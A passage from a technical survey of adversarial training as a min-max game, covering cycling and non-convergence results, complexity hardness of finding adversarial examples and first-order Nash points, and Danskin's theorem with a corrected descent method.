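| 3 | (0.89, −0.45) | 0.588 | (1, 1.5) |

From round 1 on, the second weight changes sign every round. The adversary can push the second feature past zero, so that it indicates the wrong class. Retraining then gives the feature a weight of the opposite sign, and the adversary pushes the feature the other way. Both classifiers in the cycle have a higher worst-case loss than the one trained on clean data.

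At the saddle point, w\* = (1, 0) and the worst-case loss is 0.313. The adversary lowers the first feature by the full 1 and the second by only 0.5, which turns yx into (1, 0). Any change to the second feature would give the same loss against w\*, because its weight is zero, but only setting the feature to 0 keeps w\* the defender's best response. If the adversary left the second feature unchanged, the defender's best response would be (0.89, 0.45), and the cycle would start again.

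Averaging solves the cycling problem for GDA on xy, but not for this procedure. The average of the two classifiers in the cycle is about (0.72, 0.19), with a worst-case loss of 0.428. The adversary always responds to the previous classifier, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which is too fast for the averaging proof to apply.

### Retraining to completion between attacks

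Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that this behaviour occurs throughout a class of data distributions. They assume that the features are independent given the label and that feature j has mean yμⱼ, but the distributions are otherwise arbitrary. The defender minimises the expected hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x), plus the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖₂². The adversary perturbs each data point, again by at most r per coordinate. They call a feature non-robust if |μⱼ| ≤ r, so the adversary can move its mean to zero or beyond.

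In their model of adversarial training, the players take turns playing exact best responses. A nonzero weight on a non-robust feature either becomes zero or changes sign in the next round. The squared distance between successive weight vectors is therefore at least the sum of the squared weights on non-robust features, so training can converge only if those weights tend to zero.

To show that they need not vanish, Balcan and her co-authors use an example with one robust feature, which equals the label with probability p and its negative otherwise, and many weakly informative features with 0 < μⱼ < r/2. If there are enough weak features, their variances are bounded, and λ is large enough, the classifier keeps putting weight on the weak features and never converges.

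The game nonetheless has an equilibrium in pure strategies. Its perturbation shifts each robust feature by r towards the other class and each non-robust feature by exactly its mean, as in the example with two features. All equilibria share the same classifier, which puts zero weight on every non-robust feature. The subgradient proof above also covers the hinge loss with this penalty on any finite data set, so an equilibrium exists even without the assumptions about means and independence. Those assumptions let us identify which weights are zero.

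Their remedy, which they call optimal adversarial training, is to substitute the closed form into the objective and minimise

E[max(0, 1 − y w·x + r‖w‖₁)] + (λ/2)‖w‖₂²

directly. They prove that the minimiser also ignores the non-robust features.

The experiment compared the two procedures on synthetic data with p = 0.7, d = 2,000, and weak features with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.01. It used a radius of 0.02, with 10,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. For a linear classifier, the closed form gives robust accuracy exactly, so the results do not depend on the strength of an attack. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% robust accuracy. The direct method reached 70% on both, as expected of a classifier that relies on the one robust feature. The weights fluctuated under alternating training and were more stable under the direct method. The experiment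 does not test the non-convergence theorem, because it used λ = 0.01 and the theorem's sufficient condition would need λ above 2 at these settings.

Linear classifiers were trained on MNIST to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, with 8,000 training images and 1,500 test images. At r = 64/255, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 80% for the direct method and 20% for alternation. At r = 96/255 it was about 50% and 0%, and at r = 128/255 it was 0% for both.

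These runs took five gradient steps between attacks, and varying that number gave the most informative result. With a single step, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. One additional step lowered alternation's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and two additional steps lowered it by almost 20. By Danskin's theorem, the first gradient step after an exact attack follows the gradient of φ, so the two methods are the same with one step per attack. Each further step fits outdated perturbations, which explains the drop that Balcan and her co-authors call surprising. The PGD loop of Mądry and colleagues, which most people use, takes one descent step per attack, so the non-convergence theorem describes a different procedure.

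Keeping old attacks is not enough to fix full retraining. Charles and colleagues consider a defender who keeps every adversarial example and in each round picks any linear classifier that makes no errors on the whole collection. The perturbations are Euclidean, with r below the best achievable margin. Even with two training points, the number of rounds needed to guarantee a sizeable margin can grow exponentially with the number of features. This is a worst case over the defender's choices, and a defender who picked the separator with the largest margin would succeed at once. If the defender instead takes one gradient step on the logistic loss per attack, the number of steps needed to reach margin r is only polynomial in the inverse of the gap between r and the best margin.

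### Gradient descent on the worst-case loss

When the weights must lie in a Euclidean ball of radius B, minimising φ is a standard convex problem. The adversary's reply is exact, so only the minimiser's regret contributes to the error. After T projected subgradient steps from w = 0, with a suitable step size, φ at the averaged weights exceeds its minimum by at most BG/√T, where G bounds the length of the subgradients. With d features, G is at most r√d plus the length of the longest input. In the two-feature example, 112,500 steps guarantee an error of at most 0.01. Given w\*, step 2 of the proof gives the adversary's side of the saddle point.

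Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study the harder case in which the weights are unconstrained and r < γ, so φ has no minimum. They run gradient descent on the total worst-case logistic loss with a constant step size η, solving the inner maximisation exactly at every step. When wⱼ = 0, they take the subgradient of |wⱼ| to be zero. The weight vector grows without bound, so the question is which direction it approaches.

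For every η > 0, this direction is the unit vector u that maximises the smallest worst-case margin, yᵢ u·xᵢ − r‖u‖₁, over the training set. In the example above, u is (1, 0), while ordinary training would approach (0.97, 0.24). Li and colleagues show that for Euclidean perturbations, adversarial and ordinary training approach the same direction.

In Feng and Paudice's optimality conditions, a single vector s again describes the perturbation of every example, and u is the ordinary maximum-margin classifier for the data shifted by s. So this limit also has a saddle point, formed by u and s, in the game where the payoff is the smallest margin and w has norm at most 1.

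The distance between w/‖w‖₂ and u after t steps is of order ln ln t/ln t. Li and colleagues had earlier proved a rate of 1/√(ln t), but according to Feng and Paudice, that proof required step sizes exponentially small in √d. The new rate is tight on a data set of two points. It is also very slow, since ln ln t/ln t is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. The loss falls faster, at a rate of 1/t up to logarithmic factors.

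The constants in that rate for the loss depend on the data set, and no rate holds for all data sets at once. For any r between 0 and 2 and any number of steps T > 64/r, Feng and Paudice construct a single training example on which the loss after T steps stays above a positive constant that depends only on r, whatever the step size η. The example has one feature of size 2 and 16T⁴ features of size 1/(4T²). The adversary can push all the small features past zero. If η is small, the weight on the large feature grows too slowly. If η is large, the weights on the small features jump back and forth across zero, and together they raise the loss more than the large feature lowers it. On the same example the loss goes up infinitely often, so it never reaches the steady decrease seen in ordinary logistic regression with large steps.

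This result is weaker than it sounds, because with r = 1 and T = 100 the example needs 1.6 billion features, and the constant in the proof is about 0.005, compared with a starting loss of 0.69. The example still shows that the sign flips seen under full retraining persist, in a milder form, when the defender takes one step at a time. They no longer prevent convergence on a fixed data set, but they can delay it arbitrarily long.

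Feng and Paudice also trained several kinds of neural network on CIFAR10, where no convergence theorem of this type applies. They measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in the weights with the adversarial examples held fixed. In ordinary training with full-batch gradient descent, sharpness usually rises and then hovers around 2/η. Under adversarial training, it rose and then oscillated with a downward trend. Small random perturbations of the training data did not have this effect, which suggests the attack itself causes it.

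## How hard exact and local solutions are to find

Finding the worst perturbation exactly is NP-hard for a neural network, unlike for a linear classifier. This means it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Finding parameters that withstand every perturbation is probably harder still. First-order Nash points only have to meet much weaker conditions, but proofs from 2026 show that no efficient method finds them for every smooth function. These results may not all apply to training actual networks.

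### Exact solutions

An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, and the class P contains the problems that efficient algorithms can solve. A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that an efficient algorithm can check. Deciding whether an image has an adversarial example within radius r is in NP, because the altered image is a certificate and one run of the network checks it. A problem in NP is NP-complete if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-complete problem has an efficient algorithm, which is the conjecture P ≠ NP.

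Let h be a classifier built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z). Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that, given h, an input x and a radius r, it is NP-complete to decide whether some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ r has h(x′) ≠ h(x).

A short construction from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, shows where the hardness comes from. The input to 3SAT is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all of them.

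1. Let x = (1/2, …, 1/2) and r = 1/2, so that the adversary can move each coordinate zᵢ anywhere between 0 and 1. Treat zᵢ > 1/2 as "true".
2. For each entry of a clause, set a = zᵢ, or a = 1 − zᵢ if the clause negates the variable, and compute max(0, 2a − 1). The result is positive only if a > 1/2.
3. For each clause k, add its three results to get sₖ, and compute max(0, 1 − sₖ).
4. Predict class 1 if these last numbers add up to less than 1/2, and class 0 otherwise.

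At x every sₖ is 0, so the network predicts class 0. A satisfying assignment makes every sₖ at least 1 and changes the prediction to class 1. Conversely, the network predicts class 1 only if every sₖ exceeds 1/2. Each clause then contains an entry with a > 1/2, and rounding z gives a satisfying assignment. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so computing the inner maximum exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, even for one θ and one training example.

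Training adds another search on top of this one. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems of the form "is there a u such that R(u, v) holds for every v?", where an efficient algorithm can check R for a given u and v. NP is the special case without v. In a Σ₂ᵖ problem, a proposed u is generally hard to check, because R must hold for every v. Marro and Lombardi prove that robust training is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The problem is to decide, given an input x, a radius r and a family of ReLU classifiers h_θ, whether some allowed θ gives the same prediction on the whole ball of radius r around x.

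The construction above extends to this case if some of the zᵢ are replaced with trainable biases that can only be 0 or 1, and a clause made up of a single extra input is added to keep the prediction at x in class 0. The defender must then choose the biases so that no setting of the remaining inputs satisfies the formula.

Most researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ is strictly larger than NP. A program that solved every NP problem instantly could attack any ReLU network, but if they are right, it could not train robust ones efficiently. Marro and Lombardi see this asymmetry as a reason attacks so often defeat published defences.

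Their training problem, however, concerns a single input and has no training set, average loss or requirement that the prediction be correct. If the defender could choose every weight freely, setting them all to zero would give a constant prediction, which is perfectly robust. The hardness therefore depends on limiting which parameters the defender can choose. The theorem also concerns exact robustness in the worst case, so it does not rule out a method that finds fairly robust parameters for typical data.

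### Why minimisation is easier

Researchers had reason to hope that local solutions would be easier to find, because they are in ordinary minimisation. Let g be an L-smooth function without constraints. A gradient step of size 1/L lowers g by at least ‖∇g‖²/(2L), which is more than ε²/(2L) while the gradient is longer than ε. Since g cannot fall below its minimum, gradient descent finds a point with a gradient of length at most ε within 2L(g(start) − min g)/ε² steps. If L = 1 and g starts 1 above its minimum, reaching ε = 0.01 takes at most 20,000 steps, however many variables g has. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, note that projected gradient descent achieves the same order, 1/ε², under constraints, and that no method can avoid a polynomial dependence on 1/ε.

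This argument does not work for a game, because the maximiser's steps raise f again, so no quantity is guaranteed to fall in every round. Each player can still satisfy its own first-order condition with little computation while the other's variables are held fixed, but it is hard to satisfy both conditions at the same pair of points.

### PPAD and the end of a line

NP-completeness is a poor measure of how hard first-order Nash points are to find, because it concerns deciding whether a solution exists, and on compact convex sets one always does. The class PPAD, which Papadimitriou defined in 1994, covers search problems in which a particular kind of argument guarantees a solution. Its defining problem is End-of-the-Line.

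The input to End-of-the-Line is a pair of circuits, S for "successor" and P for "predecessor", that map N-bit strings to N-bit strings. There is an arrow from u to v if S(u) = v and P(v) = u. Each string then has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. The string of zeros starts a line, and since there are finitely many strings, that line must end. The task is to find any end of a line other than the string of zeros.

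Following the line from the start always finds a solution, but it can take nearly 2^N steps, or about 10³⁰ for N = 100, although the circuits may be small enough to print. PPAD contains every search problem that an efficient algorithm can translate into End-of-the-Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if End-of-the-Line can be efficiently translated into it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Approximating a Brouwer fixed point and finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game are both PPAD-complete. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any of these problems, but the conjecture PPAD ≠ P is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because P = NP would make PPAD equal to P.

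PPAD-hardness is a white-box result, where the algorithm receives circuits that compute f and its gradient and may inspect them. It rules out an efficient algorithm only if PPAD ≠ P. A black-box bound instead counts queries to the first-order oracle. It needs no conjecture and holds even if the algorithm has unlimited computing time between queries, but it applies only to algorithms that learn about f by querying it.

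### Constraints that couple the players

In 2020, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis introduced the (ε, s)-local min-max equilibrium and showed that finding a first-order Nash point is in PPAD and is PPAD-hard. They also showed that it takes a number of queries exponential in d or 1/ε, where d is the number of variables per player. Both hardness results needed constraints that tie x and y together.

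The reason becomes clear from a simplified proof, which Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, summarise. It starts from a variational inequality: given a map F, find z in the cube [0, 1]^d with F(z) · (z′ − z) ≥ 0 for every z′ in the cube. This is PPAD-hard even for some linear maps F. Now take the game

f(x, y) = F(x) · (x − y).

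The objective's gradient in y is −F(x). Its gradient in x is F(x) plus a term proportional to x − y, which comes from differentiating F. If x and y are nearly equal, this extra term is negligible and both players move in the direction −F(x). The pair then behaves like a single point z that can stop only where it approximately solves the variational inequality. The coupled constraints are meant to keep x and y close.

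This game is linear in y, so the maximiser's problem is concave, and polynomially many queries are enough to solve the game when each player has its own constraints. In adversarial training the players' constraints are not coupled, so the 2020 hardness theorem does not apply to it.

### Hardness without coupling

In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved that the problem is hard even without coupling. Finding a first-order Nash point on [0, 1]^d × [0, 1]^d is PPAD-hard even if 1/ε, the smoothness constant, the Lipschitz constant and the range of f all grow only polynomially with d. Unless PPAD = P, no algorithm solves the problem in time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

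Earlier hardness proofs for Nash equilibria used imitation. One player chooses x to reduce its distance from F(y), the other chooses y to reduce its distance from x, and at an equilibrium x is a fixed point of F. This construction fails in a zero-sum game because any payoff that rewards the second player for moving y toward x also rewards the first player for moving x away from y.

If a function H(x, y) is zero whenever x = y, it must have a first-order Nash point with x = y. The gradients in x and y at any point (z, z) are opposites, so both players move in the same direction, and by Brouwer's theorem there is a z at which neither can move. Since these unwanted solutions can't be avoided, Bernasconi and Castiglioni make them hard to find. They combine two PPAD-complete problems so that any first-order Nash point solves at least one of them.

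The first problem, Pure-Circuit, concerns a circuit whose wires may form loops. Each node takes the value 0, 1 or ⊥, where ⊥ stands for anything in between. A NOR gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 if at least one input is 1. A PURIFY gate copies a 0 or 1 to both of its outputs, and if its input is ⊥, at least one output must still be 0 or 1. A loop that feeds a node its own negation has a solution only if the node takes the value ⊥. The other problem, LinVI, is the variational inequality for a linear map F(z) = Dz + c with m variables. LinVI is PPAD-complete even for some constant accuracy ρ.

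With the signs changed so that x minimises, the construction works as follows.

1. For each node q of the circuit, each player has K vectors of m variables, x₁, …, x_K and y₁, …, y_K. These are the copies. Node q has the value 1 if the squared distances ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖² add up to at least 3m + 1, the value 0 if they add up to at most 3m, and ⊥ otherwise.
2. From the distances at the inputs of the gate that feeds node q, smooth step functions compute a number s_q between 0 and 1. This is the value that node q should have.
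3. Node q contributes s_q · Σᵢ F(xᵢ) · (xᵢ − yᵢ) + Σᵢ Mᵢ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖² to f, where the numbers Mᵢ are evenly spaced from a large negative value to a large positive one.

Other gates take node q as input, so moving xᵢ also changes what they compute. This adds an unwanted term 2e(xᵢ − yᵢ) to the gradient in xᵢ, where e is the same for every copy of the node but unknown in advance. Adding the gradient of the quadratic term gives 2(Mᵢ + e)(xᵢ − yᵢ). Each Mᵢ is therefore a guess at −e, and a correct guess cancels the unwanted term.

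In copies where the guess Mᵢ is far from −e, one of the players gains by bringing xᵢ and yᵢ closer together. This is the minimiser if Mᵢ + e is positive and the maximiser if it is negative. At a first-order Nash point, the distance between xᵢ and yᵢ is therefore at most of order 1/|Mᵢ + e|. Since the guesses are evenly spaced, the sum of these distances grows at most like the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows like log K. The distances also limit the size of e, so e grows at most like log K too. The range of the guesses grows in proportion to K, so with enough copies, many guesses are close to −e.

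Suppose s_q = 1 and consider a copy with a good guess. If xᵢ and yᵢ are close, the earlier argument for the game F(x) · (x − y) applies, and xᵢ solves LinVI. If they are not close in any well-guessed copy, the distances between them add up to more than the threshold, and node q correctly has the value 1. If s_q = 0, the distance is tiny in all but at most two copies, and node q correctly has the value 0. So every first-order Nash point gives a solution of LinVI or Pure-Circuit, either of which gives a solution of End-of-the-Line.

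The polynomials in this proof are very large. For a circuit with k nodes, it uses K = 2⁶⁴m¹⁴k²/ρ⁸ copies and an accuracy of ε = ρ¹⁸/(2¹⁴⁰m²⁸k⁴). Even in the smallest instances, each player therefore has more than 10¹⁹ variables, and ε is below 10⁻⁴². If m and k grow together, ε shrinks roughly like d^(−1.8), before one rescales f to a fixed size and smoothness. Theorems of this type describe only how the difficulty grows, so they don't establish how hard a problem of a particular size is.

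### Exponentially many queries

Bernasconi and Castiglioni's proof gives no bound on queries. Pure-Circuit has no oracle, since the algorithm sees the whole circuit, and polynomially many queries are enough to solve the kind of LinVI instances they use. In May, Bernasconi and colleagues added a gate to Pure-Circuit whose output comes from a black-box function of its input bits, and replaced LinVI with a smooth map whose fixed points are hard to find. Their lower bound on queries ultimately comes from a theorem of Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis (1989) that finding approximate Brouwer fixed points can take exponentially many queries.

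The argument works only if answering one query about f doesn't take too many calls to the black box. Because f must also be defined between bit strings, interpolating naively among all 2^N strings could require the black box's value at every one. The proof uses an interpolation in which a string affects f only at points within 1/3 of it in every coordinate. Each point is that close to at most one string, so each use of the gate needs at most one call.

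The resulting theorem is unconditional. For functions f with values in [−1, 1], where f and its gradient are both 1-Lipschitz, any algorithm needs 2^(d^c) queries in the worst case for some constant c > 0, at an accuracy ε that shrinks polynomially with d. The bound still holds if the oracle also returns second derivatives, or derivatives up to any fixed order, so it applies to Newton-type methods too.

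The constant c is small because a circuit with V nodes requires a number of queries exponential in V^(1/3), and the construction gives each player on the order of V¹² variables. The exponent therefore grows like d^(1/36), which is about 1.5 for a million variables and reaches 10 only at d = 10³⁶. The accuracy is of order 1/d before rescaling. Bernasconi and colleagues leave open the case where ε stays constant as d grows, in which d^(O(1/ε)) queries might suffice.

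### Quadratic polynomials

The functions in these proofs are complicated, but the problem is also hard for simple ones. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved in June that finding a first-order Nash point on the cube is PPAD-hard even for polynomials of degree 2, again with ε shrinking polynomially in d. It remains PPAD-hard if no variable appears squared and each appears in at most three terms. They note that Anagnostides, Panageas, Sandholm and Yan obtained similar results at the same time.

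The proof first replaces the smooth step functions with products. Let D_u be the total squared distance at node u. The minimiser controls a variable b_u in [0, 1], and the objective includes the term b_u(3m − D_u), so the minimiser sets b_u to 1 if D_u is above 3m and to 0 if it is below. Another term, τg(b_u + b_v − 1/2) with a small weight τ, makes the minimiser set g to 1 only if b_u and b_v are both 0, which is a NOR gate. The LinVI game is added with the even smaller weight τ². Terms with small weights barely affect the choices determined by terms with larger weights. The result is a polynomial of degree 3.

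Next, the proof writes products of three variables as combinations of cubes and replaces each cube u³ with a quadratic whose derivative in u is nearly the same. To do this, it gives the maximiser new variables z₁, …, z_J in [0, 1] and uses

P(u, z) = Σᵢ aᵢ(u − i/J)zᵢ, with aᵢ = 6i/J².

The maximiser sets zᵢ to 1 if i/J is below u and to 0 if it is above. The derivative of P with respect to u is therefore the sum of the aᵢ for which i/J is below u. This sum is a step function of u that approximates 3u². For example, with J = 10 and u = 0.55, the sum is 0.9 and 3u² is 0.9075.

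This result is white-box and conditional, and no exponential lower bound on queries is possible here. The gradient of a quadratic in 2d variables is a linear function plus a constant, so 2d + 1 gradient queries determine it. Unless PPAD = P, an algorithm can learn f from these queries and still be unable to find a first-order Nash point efficiently.

Degree 2 is also the lowest degree at which this hardness can occur, because a polynomial that is linear in each player's variables is convex-concave. A quadratic can be hard only if it is nonconvex in x and nonconcave in y.

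### One variable per player

The proofs so far require high dimension. In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (October 2026), Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues studied the smallest possible game, in which each player chooses one number in [0, 1]. For a single player with one variable, bisection on the sign of the derivative finds a stationary point in O(log(1/ε)) queries. Kalavasis and colleagues asked whether a similarly fast method exists for two such players.

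Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani proved in 2021 that the class CLS, short for continuous local search, consists of exactly the problems that are in both PPAD and PLS. PLS contains search problems in which every candidate has a value, an efficient rule looks for a neighbour with a lower value, and a solution is a candidate that the rule cannot improve. They also proved that finding a fixed point of gradient descent is CLS-complete. That problem is in PLS because each descent step lowers the function's value. Descent-ascent has no quantity that falls at each step, which is consistent with the PPAD-completeness of finding its fixed points in high dimension.

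Kalavasis and colleagues prove that finding a fixed point of GDA is CLS-hard even with one variable per player. The hardness result is white-box and depends on CLS containing problems outside P. It also requires an exponentially small ε, so it rules out only algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy.

Their black-box bound is unconditional but covers only deterministic algorithms, which need on the order of 1/√ε queries to find a fixed point of GDA to accuracy ε. The proof uses a path on an N × N grid that starts at the lower left corner and moves only right or up. Away from the path, f equals x − y plus a constant, so the minimiser moves left and the maximiser moves down, towards the corner where the path starts. At every point on the path before its end, at least one player can improve. The algorithm has to trace the path, which takes on the order of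 N queries. Shrinking the grid to the unit square while keeping the smoothness constant turns an accuracy of 0.01 into 0.01/N². For first-order Nash points, which measure accuracy differently, the same construction gives a bound of order ε^(−1/3).

With two variables in total, trying every point of a fine grid finds a fixed point with on the order of 1/ε² queries, which is polynomial in 1/ε. But every two further digits of accuracy multiply the lower bound on queries by 10, whereas bisection needs only about seven more queries.

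| Problem | Accuracy | White-box result | Black-box result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonconvex minimisation | Any ε | Efficient for 1/ε polynomial in d | Order 1/ε² queries suffice |
| Game with coupled constraints | 1/ε polynomial in d | PPAD-hard | Exponentially many queries |
| Game with independent constraints | 1/ε polynomial in d | PPAD-hard | Exponentially many queries |
| The same, for quadratic f | 1/ε polynomial in d | PPAD-hard | 2d + 1 gradient queries determine ∇f |
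| The same, with one variable per player | ε exponentially small for the white-box result | CLS-hard | At least order 1/√ε queries for deterministic algorithms |

### What carries over to adversarial training

Bernasconi and Castiglioni's theorem shows that smoothness alone cannot justify an efficiency guarantee, so any such guarantee for adversarial training has to use another property of the problem, such as a concave inner problem or a small perturbation set. They write that practitioners' trouble with training adversarial systems mirrors the lack of efficient algorithms, and they offer the theorem as "a more fundamental reason for this failure". That claim goes further than the theorem, which does not show that the losses of real networks are among the hard functions. The constructions in all four papers from 2026 encode circuits, fixed-point problems or paths in f, and none starts from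 a network's loss on data.

The quadratic result does, however, extend to an artificial training problem.

1. Take a quadratic f(θ, y) from the hard family, with values between −1 and 1. Use one training example, x = (1/2, …, 1/2), and an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2, so that x + δ can be any y in [0, 1]^d.
2. Let the trainable parameters be d biases θⱼ, each restricted to [0, 1] and each feeding a unit with no other input. Freeze all other weights.
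3. Compute products with units that square their input, using ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4, and combine them with frozen weights so that the network outputs f(θ, y).
4. Train with the logistic loss ln(1 + exp(f)). Its gradient is the gradient of f multiplied by a number between 0.26 and 0.74.

A first-order Nash point of this training problem with accuracy ε is also a first-order Nash point of f with accuracy at most 4ε. Finding one is therefore PPAD-hard, even with a single training example. Such a network would not be trained in practice, but it shows that finding these points can be as hard for a loss on data as for a general function if most of the weights are fixed.

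If all the weights are free, however, a first-order stationary point is easy to find. In a network with at least one hidden layer and a smooth activation function that is zero at zero, such as tanh, there is one where every weight and hidden bias is zero and the output biases make the predicted probabilities match the class frequencies in the training data. The output doesn't depend on the input there, so the gradient in δ is zero. The gradient in the last layer's weights is zero because the hidden units output zero, and the gradient in the earlier layers is zero because the last layer's weights are zero. With cross-entropy loss, the output biases are already optimal, so their gradient is zero too.

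This point is an exact first-order Nash point, and finding it requires no search. It is also φ-stationary, because the gradient in θ is zero for every perturbation. The classifier ignores its input, so it is stable under every perturbation but useless for classification. A hardness theorem for ordinary adversarial training would therefore have to be about finding something more than a first-order Nash point, for example one whose worst-case loss is clearly below that of the constant classifier.

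## What a step of adversarial training guarantees

The PGD loop attacks the current network, takes one descent step on θ at the perturbed inputs, and repeats, without checking whether it has reached a solution of any kind. A step does not always lower the worst-case loss φ, even when the attack finds the worst perturbation exactly. The loop is usually justified by the claim that every step lowers φ, but only a weaker guarantee holds.

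### Danskin's theorem and a false corollary

Consider a single training example, and let f(θ, δ) be its loss under the perturbation δ, so that φ(θ) is the maximum of f(θ, δ) over S. The directional derivative φ′(θ; h) is the rate at which φ changes as θ starts to move along the vector h:

φ′(θ; h) = limit of (φ(θ + th) − φ(θ))/t as t > 0 shrinks to 0.

If this is negative, h is a descent direction, and a short enough step along h lowers φ.

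Danskin's theorem requires S to be compact and the gradient of f in θ, written ∇f here, to be continuous in θ and δ together. It then gives

φ′(θ; h) = max { h · ∇f(θ, δ) : δ attains the maximum at θ }.

If a perturbation's loss is below the maximum at θ, it stays below the maximum when θ changes by a small enough amount. Only the maximisers at θ therefore matter, and the rate of change of φ in the direction h is the largest of the rates at which their losses change. If there is only one maximiser δ\*, the right-hand side is linear in h, and φ has the gradient ∇f(θ, δ\*).

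Short accounts often leave out the condition that the maximiser is unique. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), for instance, describes the theorem as equating the gradient of a maximum with the gradient of the objective at the optimum. It adds that the theorem does not strictly apply to PGD, which solves the inner problem only approximately.

Mądry and colleagues state the theorem correctly but draw a false corollary from it. They claim that if δ is any maximiser and g = ∇f(θ, δ) is not zero, then −g is a descent direction for φ. They use the theorem to show that the derivative of φ along g is at least g · g, so φ rises along g, and they conclude that φ falls along −g. This follows if φ is differentiable, but at a kink a function can rise in both directions.

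Take

φ(θ) = max(2θ₁ + θ₂, −θ₁ + θ₂).

This is the worst-case loss for f(θ, δ) = θ₂ + (1 + 3δ)θ₁/2 with δ between −1 and 1, because f is linear in δ and so reaches its maximum at an end of the interval. At the origin, both ends give the same loss, but the gradient in θ is (2, 1) for δ = 1 and (−1, 1) for δ = −1.

- A step of length η against (2, 1), meaning η times the vector, leads to (−2η, −η), where φ = η.
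- The same step against (−1, 1) leads to (η, −η), where φ is again η.
- A step against (0, 1) leads to (0, −η), where φ = −η.

A training step with either gradient that an exact attack could return at the ends therefore raises φ, however small η is. The convex hull of the two gradients is the line segment between them, and its shortest vector is (0, 1).

Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, gives a simpler counterexample, φ(x) = |x|, which is the maximum of xδ over δ between −1 and 1. At x = 0 the attack may return δ = 1. The gradient is then 1, but a step to the left raises φ. This example is limited because 0 is the minimum of φ, so no descent direction exists there. The two-parameter example avoids this limitation because its φ has no minimum.

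### Combining several worst perturbations

*Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) identified the error and proposed a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). DDi uses several adversarial examples per step, and *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes how DDi combines them. The method is stated below for exact maximisers.

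1. Find M perturbations that attain the maximum.
2. Compute the gradients g₁, …, g_M of the loss in θ at these perturbations.
3. Choose weights α₁, …, α_M, none negative and with sum 1, that make u = α₁g₁ + … + α_M g_M as short as possible.
4. Step along −u.

In the example above, the weights are 1/3 and 2/3 and u is (0, 1). To see why the method works in general, take any gradient g in the hull. Since u is the shortest vector in the hull, moving from u towards g can't give a shorter one, so u · (g − u) ≥ 0, and hence u · g ≥ ‖u‖². If the M gradients have the same hull as those of all the maximisers, Danskin's theorem gives φ′(θ; −u) ≤ −‖u‖². If u is zero, no descent direction exists and θ is a stationary point of φ. With M = 1 the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

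The experiments give DDi limited support. On CIFAR10, DDi was more stable than PGD and raised robustness faster early in training when the networks had smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values. PGD training still did better on networks with the more usual ReLU units and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher, a co-author, told his students that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

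Slides by Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, show that restarted attacks end at perturbations that are far apart but have nearly equal losses, as Mądry and colleagues had found. He concludes that optimised perturbations are typically not unique. This does not show how often exact ties occur, because the losses are only nearly equal. Distant perturbations are also harmless if the loss has the same gradient in θ at both, which the distance between them does not measure.

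Exact ties between perturbations with different gradients are rare among all possible θ. If f is Lipschitz in θ, so is φ, and a Lipschitz function is differentiable at almost every point. At such a point all maximisers δ share the same gradient, because each f(·, δ) is at most φ everywhere and equals φ there. The false corollary therefore holds at almost every θ. But minimising φ steers θ towards ties, because lowering the highest of several losses tends to bring it down to the level of the next one.

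Near a tie, a step of ordinary size can also raise φ. In the example, if θ₁ is a small positive number s, the maximiser is unique and −(2, 1) is a descent direction, but a step with η > 3s crosses the kink and raises φ by η − 3s.

### Progress without descent

The PGD loop can still make progress when some of its steps raise φ. The earlier example illustrates this with η = 0.1 and an attack that returns δ = 1 whenever there is a tie.

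| Steps taken | θ | Gradient at the maximiser | φ(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (−0.2, −0.1) | (−1, 1) | 0.1 |
| 2 | (−0.1, −0.2) | (−1, 1) | −0.1 |
| 3 | (0, −0.3) | (2, 1) | −0.3 |

The first step raises φ, but after three steps φ has fallen by 0.3, the same decrease that three steps of DDi would give. Over this three-step cycle the loop uses (2, 1) once and (−1, 1) twice, so its average step is along (0, −1). Successive steps therefore produce the same weighted average that DDi computes within each step, using one attack per step instead of several.

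A standard argument for weakly convex functions turns this into a general guarantee. Suppose f is L-smooth and G-Lipschitz in θ. Let φ_λ be the Moreau envelope of φ with λ = 1/(2L), a smoothed copy of φ used to measure φ-stationarity. Let θ̂ be the point that attains the minimum in the envelope at θ, and let D be the distance from θ to θ̂. Let v = ∇f(θ, δ), where δ is one exact maximiser.

1. By smoothness, φ(θ̂) ≥ f(θ̂, δ) ≥ φ(θ) + v · (θ̂ − θ) − (L/2)D².
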